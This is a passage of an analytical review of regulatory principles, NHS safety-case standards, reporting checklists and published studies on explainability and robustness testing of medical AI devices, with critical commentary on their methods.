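The FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published non-binding joint principles on transparency in June 2024. The agencies recommend telling users about a device's intended use, development and performance and, "when available", its logic. This qualifier allows for models that nobody can explain.

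Some American rules for particular kinds of device are binding. For example, manufacturers of software that diagnoses eye disease from retinal photographs must provide clinical data on how much its performance varies with the user and the camera. The FDA created this device category in 2018 when it authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease. In a study of 900 patients at ten primary care sites, the device correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and 89.5% of the others.

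The FDA authorised IDx-DR for use with one model of camera. Staff can easily check this condition, and it avoids the problem that D'Amour and colleagues found when they tested similar networks on an unfamiliar camera.

### The UK expert group

The MHRA also brought together clinicians, data scientists and regulators, including members from NHS England, to discuss explanations in medical devices. Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices*. They recommend that developers and hospitals:

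- prefer a simple model if it performs about as well as a complex one;
- compare several models, and ask clinicians whether each model's most important features suit the intended use;
- consider the limits of the test data, such as how much of each patient's history it covers;
- train staff to recognise when to disregard a prediction.

The regulators in the group also wanted documentation to list the patients and situations for which a model performs badly. Finding those situations requires robustness tests, but the recommendations do not mention these tests. Alattal and colleagues do call robustness important, and define it as keeping performance when the input features vary slightly.

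The group based its discussion on three models that predict heart attacks, built from the records of 10,000 artificial patients. The five most important features differed between the models, and the regulators saw this as a reason to compare several models before choosing one. However, the researchers had measured importance differently for each model. They used odds ratios for the logistic regression, impurity importance for the random forest and permutation importance for the neural network.

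Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the measures. Age ranked first in the random forest but was not in the logistic regression's top five. An odds ratio for age usually describes the effect of one year. If that ratio were 1.05, age would rank low, yet a difference of 30 years would multiply the odds by 1.05³⁰, or about 4.3. That is more than the odds ratio of 3.95 for atrial fibrillation, which ranked second.

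#### Eight clinicians and ten patients

In a pilot study, eight clinicians judged ten artificial patients on their own, then again after seeing a neural network's prediction, its confidence and an explanation from LIME. Their majority verdict initially differed from the network's in six cases, and they changed it to match in five of these. One change replaced a right answer with a wrong one, which the regulators saw as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. The majority seems to have gone from six correct answers to nine.

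This is weak evidence that explanations help, because the clinicians saw the explanation and the prediction together. The network was right about eight of the ten patients, so following its predictions would also have improved the clinicians' score. A comparison group that saw only the predictions would show what the explanations added.

The clinicians said the explanations increased their confidence, especially when they matched what the clinicians already knew. But an explanation can be medically sensible even when the prediction is wrong. In one of the workshop's examples, the network classified a low-risk patient as high-risk with 97% confidence. LIME attributed this to age, atrial fibrillation, kidney disease and stroke, which the experts considered valid reasons.

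### Explanations in NHS safety cases

Two NHS standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, require a hazard log and a clinical safety case for health software. The hazard log records what could go wrong and how staff or software will control it. The safety case explains why the remaining risks are acceptable. The standards were designed for software that behaves predictably and do not define what evidence is required for an AI model.

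Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, proposes adding explanation results to these documents at five stages.

| Stage | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|
| Identifying hazards | SHAP summaries and feature rankings |
| Validation | SHAP or LIME for single cases, with sensitivity and counterfactual checks |
| Clinical evaluation | Clinicians' assessment of how usable the explanations are |
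| Controlling risks | A record that links the findings to the safety argument |
| Monitoring after release | Changes in explanations over time |

The second stage nearly combines the two methods, because developers would use sensitivity and counterfactual checks to verify that they had dealt with a hazard.

Gigiu illustrates the framework with a simulated sepsis model. SHAP shows that the model relies heavily on age and white blood cell count but little on lactate and breathing rate, so it might miss unusual cases. The developers enter this risk in the hazard log, add training data and retrain the model. SHAP and partial dependence results then show a better balance between the features, and LIME explanations look medically sensible. Clinicians also review contrasting examples.

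This is a good use of SHAP to find a hazard, but better-balanced attributions do not show that the hazard is gone. The retrained model might still miss a patient whose main warning sign is a high lactate. The hazard log would be more useful if it recorded how predicted risk changes as lactate rises, and how many real patients like this the model missed before and after retraining.

Monitoring explanations can also raise false alarms. SHAP values depend on the patients as well as the model, so their averages can change because the hospital admits older people, even if the model is the same. Developers could check whether the model itself has changed by regularly running it on the same test patients. If its predictions stay the same, the model has probably not changed.

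Gigiu regards explanations as supporting evidence, read alongside tests of performance, bias and safety. The framework is still a proposal, and its one worked example does not come from a real hospital.

### What the checklists ask authors to report

Reporting guidelines list what a paper should include. They can influence a study's design if researchers read them early enough, but following them does not make a model safe.

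| Document | Explanation | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024), for studies of prediction models | No separate set of tests | Differences between development and evaluation data; performance in subgroups |
| FUTURE-AI (2025), for trustworthy medical AI | One of six principles | Another of the six principles |
| CLIX-M (2025), for studies that use explanation methods | The subject of the whole checklist | Stability of the explanations |

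TRIPOD+AI is a checklist of 27 main items. Zhang and colleagues note that it focuses on complete reporting of methods rather than on how to interpret a model. They sometimes cite item 12e as a requirement for interpretability, but that item covers performance measures, such as discrimination and calibration.

FUTURE-AI, a broader guideline for developing and using medical AI, recommends testing a model against variations that occur in practice and evaluating explanations with users. These are separate recommendations, so a developer can follow both without testing the features that an explanation highlights.

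#### CLIX-M

Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025) developed the 14-item checklist in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* because existing checklists give too little guidance on evaluating explanations. Under CLIX-M, authors should state an explanation's purpose and have clinicians rate its relevance, coherence and usefulness for action on four-point scales. They should also report whether different explanation methods agree and how certain the explanation is, which they can assess by, for instance, retraining the model with different random seeds.

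The item on "robustness" concerns the explanations, not the model. Under this item, authors who combine several explanation methods should describe how they did so. Brankovic and colleagues suggest that a majority vote or weighted sum can reduce disagreement between methods, but combining them can hide useful information. For instance, averaging conditional and marginal SHAP values could conceal that a model ignores BMI.

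Item 12 of the checklist relates most closely to a model's failures. Researchers compare the values of the most influential features between patients the model classified correctly and those it classified incorrectly. If most missed sepsis cases had a normal white blood cell count, for example, the model might rely too much on that count. The next step would be to change the count in individual records and see how the prediction changes, but the checklist does not include this. Brankovic and colleagues call CLIX-M provisional and plan to have an expert panel develop it further.

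#### Proposals that go further

Zhang and colleagues propose a stability test in which researchers repeat the SHAP analysis on 1,000 resampled datasets or with several random seeds. The model fails if its most influential features change rank substantially or their effects change direction. Zhang and colleagues do not say how large a change in rank is substantial.

*Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) sets out what developers should prepare before a clinical evaluation. Its framework covers explanations separately from calibration, uncertainty and robustness. It recommends hiding important features to check whether an explanation is faithful, and testing the model with missing data, in subgroups and at other hospitals. As in FUTURE-AI, the explanation does not determine which robustness tests to run.

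### What published studies do

*A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues, 2026) covers 213 studies published between January 2018 and March 2026.

| Practice | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Used an explanation method | 40 | 18.8% |
| Tested the model on an external dataset | 40 | 18.8% |
| Reported loss of performance from noise, lower resolution or a change of setting | 0 | 0% |

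Even the first figure may make the field look better than it is. The review lists 15 of the studies with explanations but does not specify the method for eight of them, so a reader cannot tell what those eight explanations mean.

The share with external validation is much higher than Marconi and Cabitza's 3.7%, but the figures are not directly comparable because Brak's team read whole papers and used a generous definition. Most of the 40 studies trained a model on one public dataset and tested it on another. Very few used patients from independent hospitals. Some trained and tested a model on different editions of BraTS, a public collection of brain scans. These editions share many patients, so the test may have included patients from the training data.

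This may help explain why, among studies that measured how well a model outlines tumours, those with external validation had slightly better average scores than the others (0.905 against 0.887, where 1 is a perfect match). The result is surprising because external tests usually lower a model's score. The difference could be due to chance, and since the studies tested different models, it does not show that any of them works equally well at a new hospital.

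The figure for robustness is zero partly because the reviewers recorded only the three kinds of loss in the table. They accept that they may have missed informal tests. One study in their review measured how well tumours were outlined when one type of scan was missing. The score was 0.901 with the real scan, 0.688 without it, and 0.873 with a computer-generated replacement. Balendran and colleagues identified missing data as one of eight robustness concepts, so this counts as a robustness test by their definition.

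Comparable figures for other fields are hard to find. Brak's team compared their review with five earlier brain-tumour reviews, none of which had assessed robustness.

The review does not report how many studies used both an explanation method and external validation. Three of the eight studies it describes in detail did both, so the total is between 3 and 40. If the two practices were unrelated, we would expect about eight (18.8% of 40). Even a study that does both may treat them as separate tasks, showing heatmaps for a few correctly classified scans in one part of the paper and reporting accuracy on a second dataset in another.
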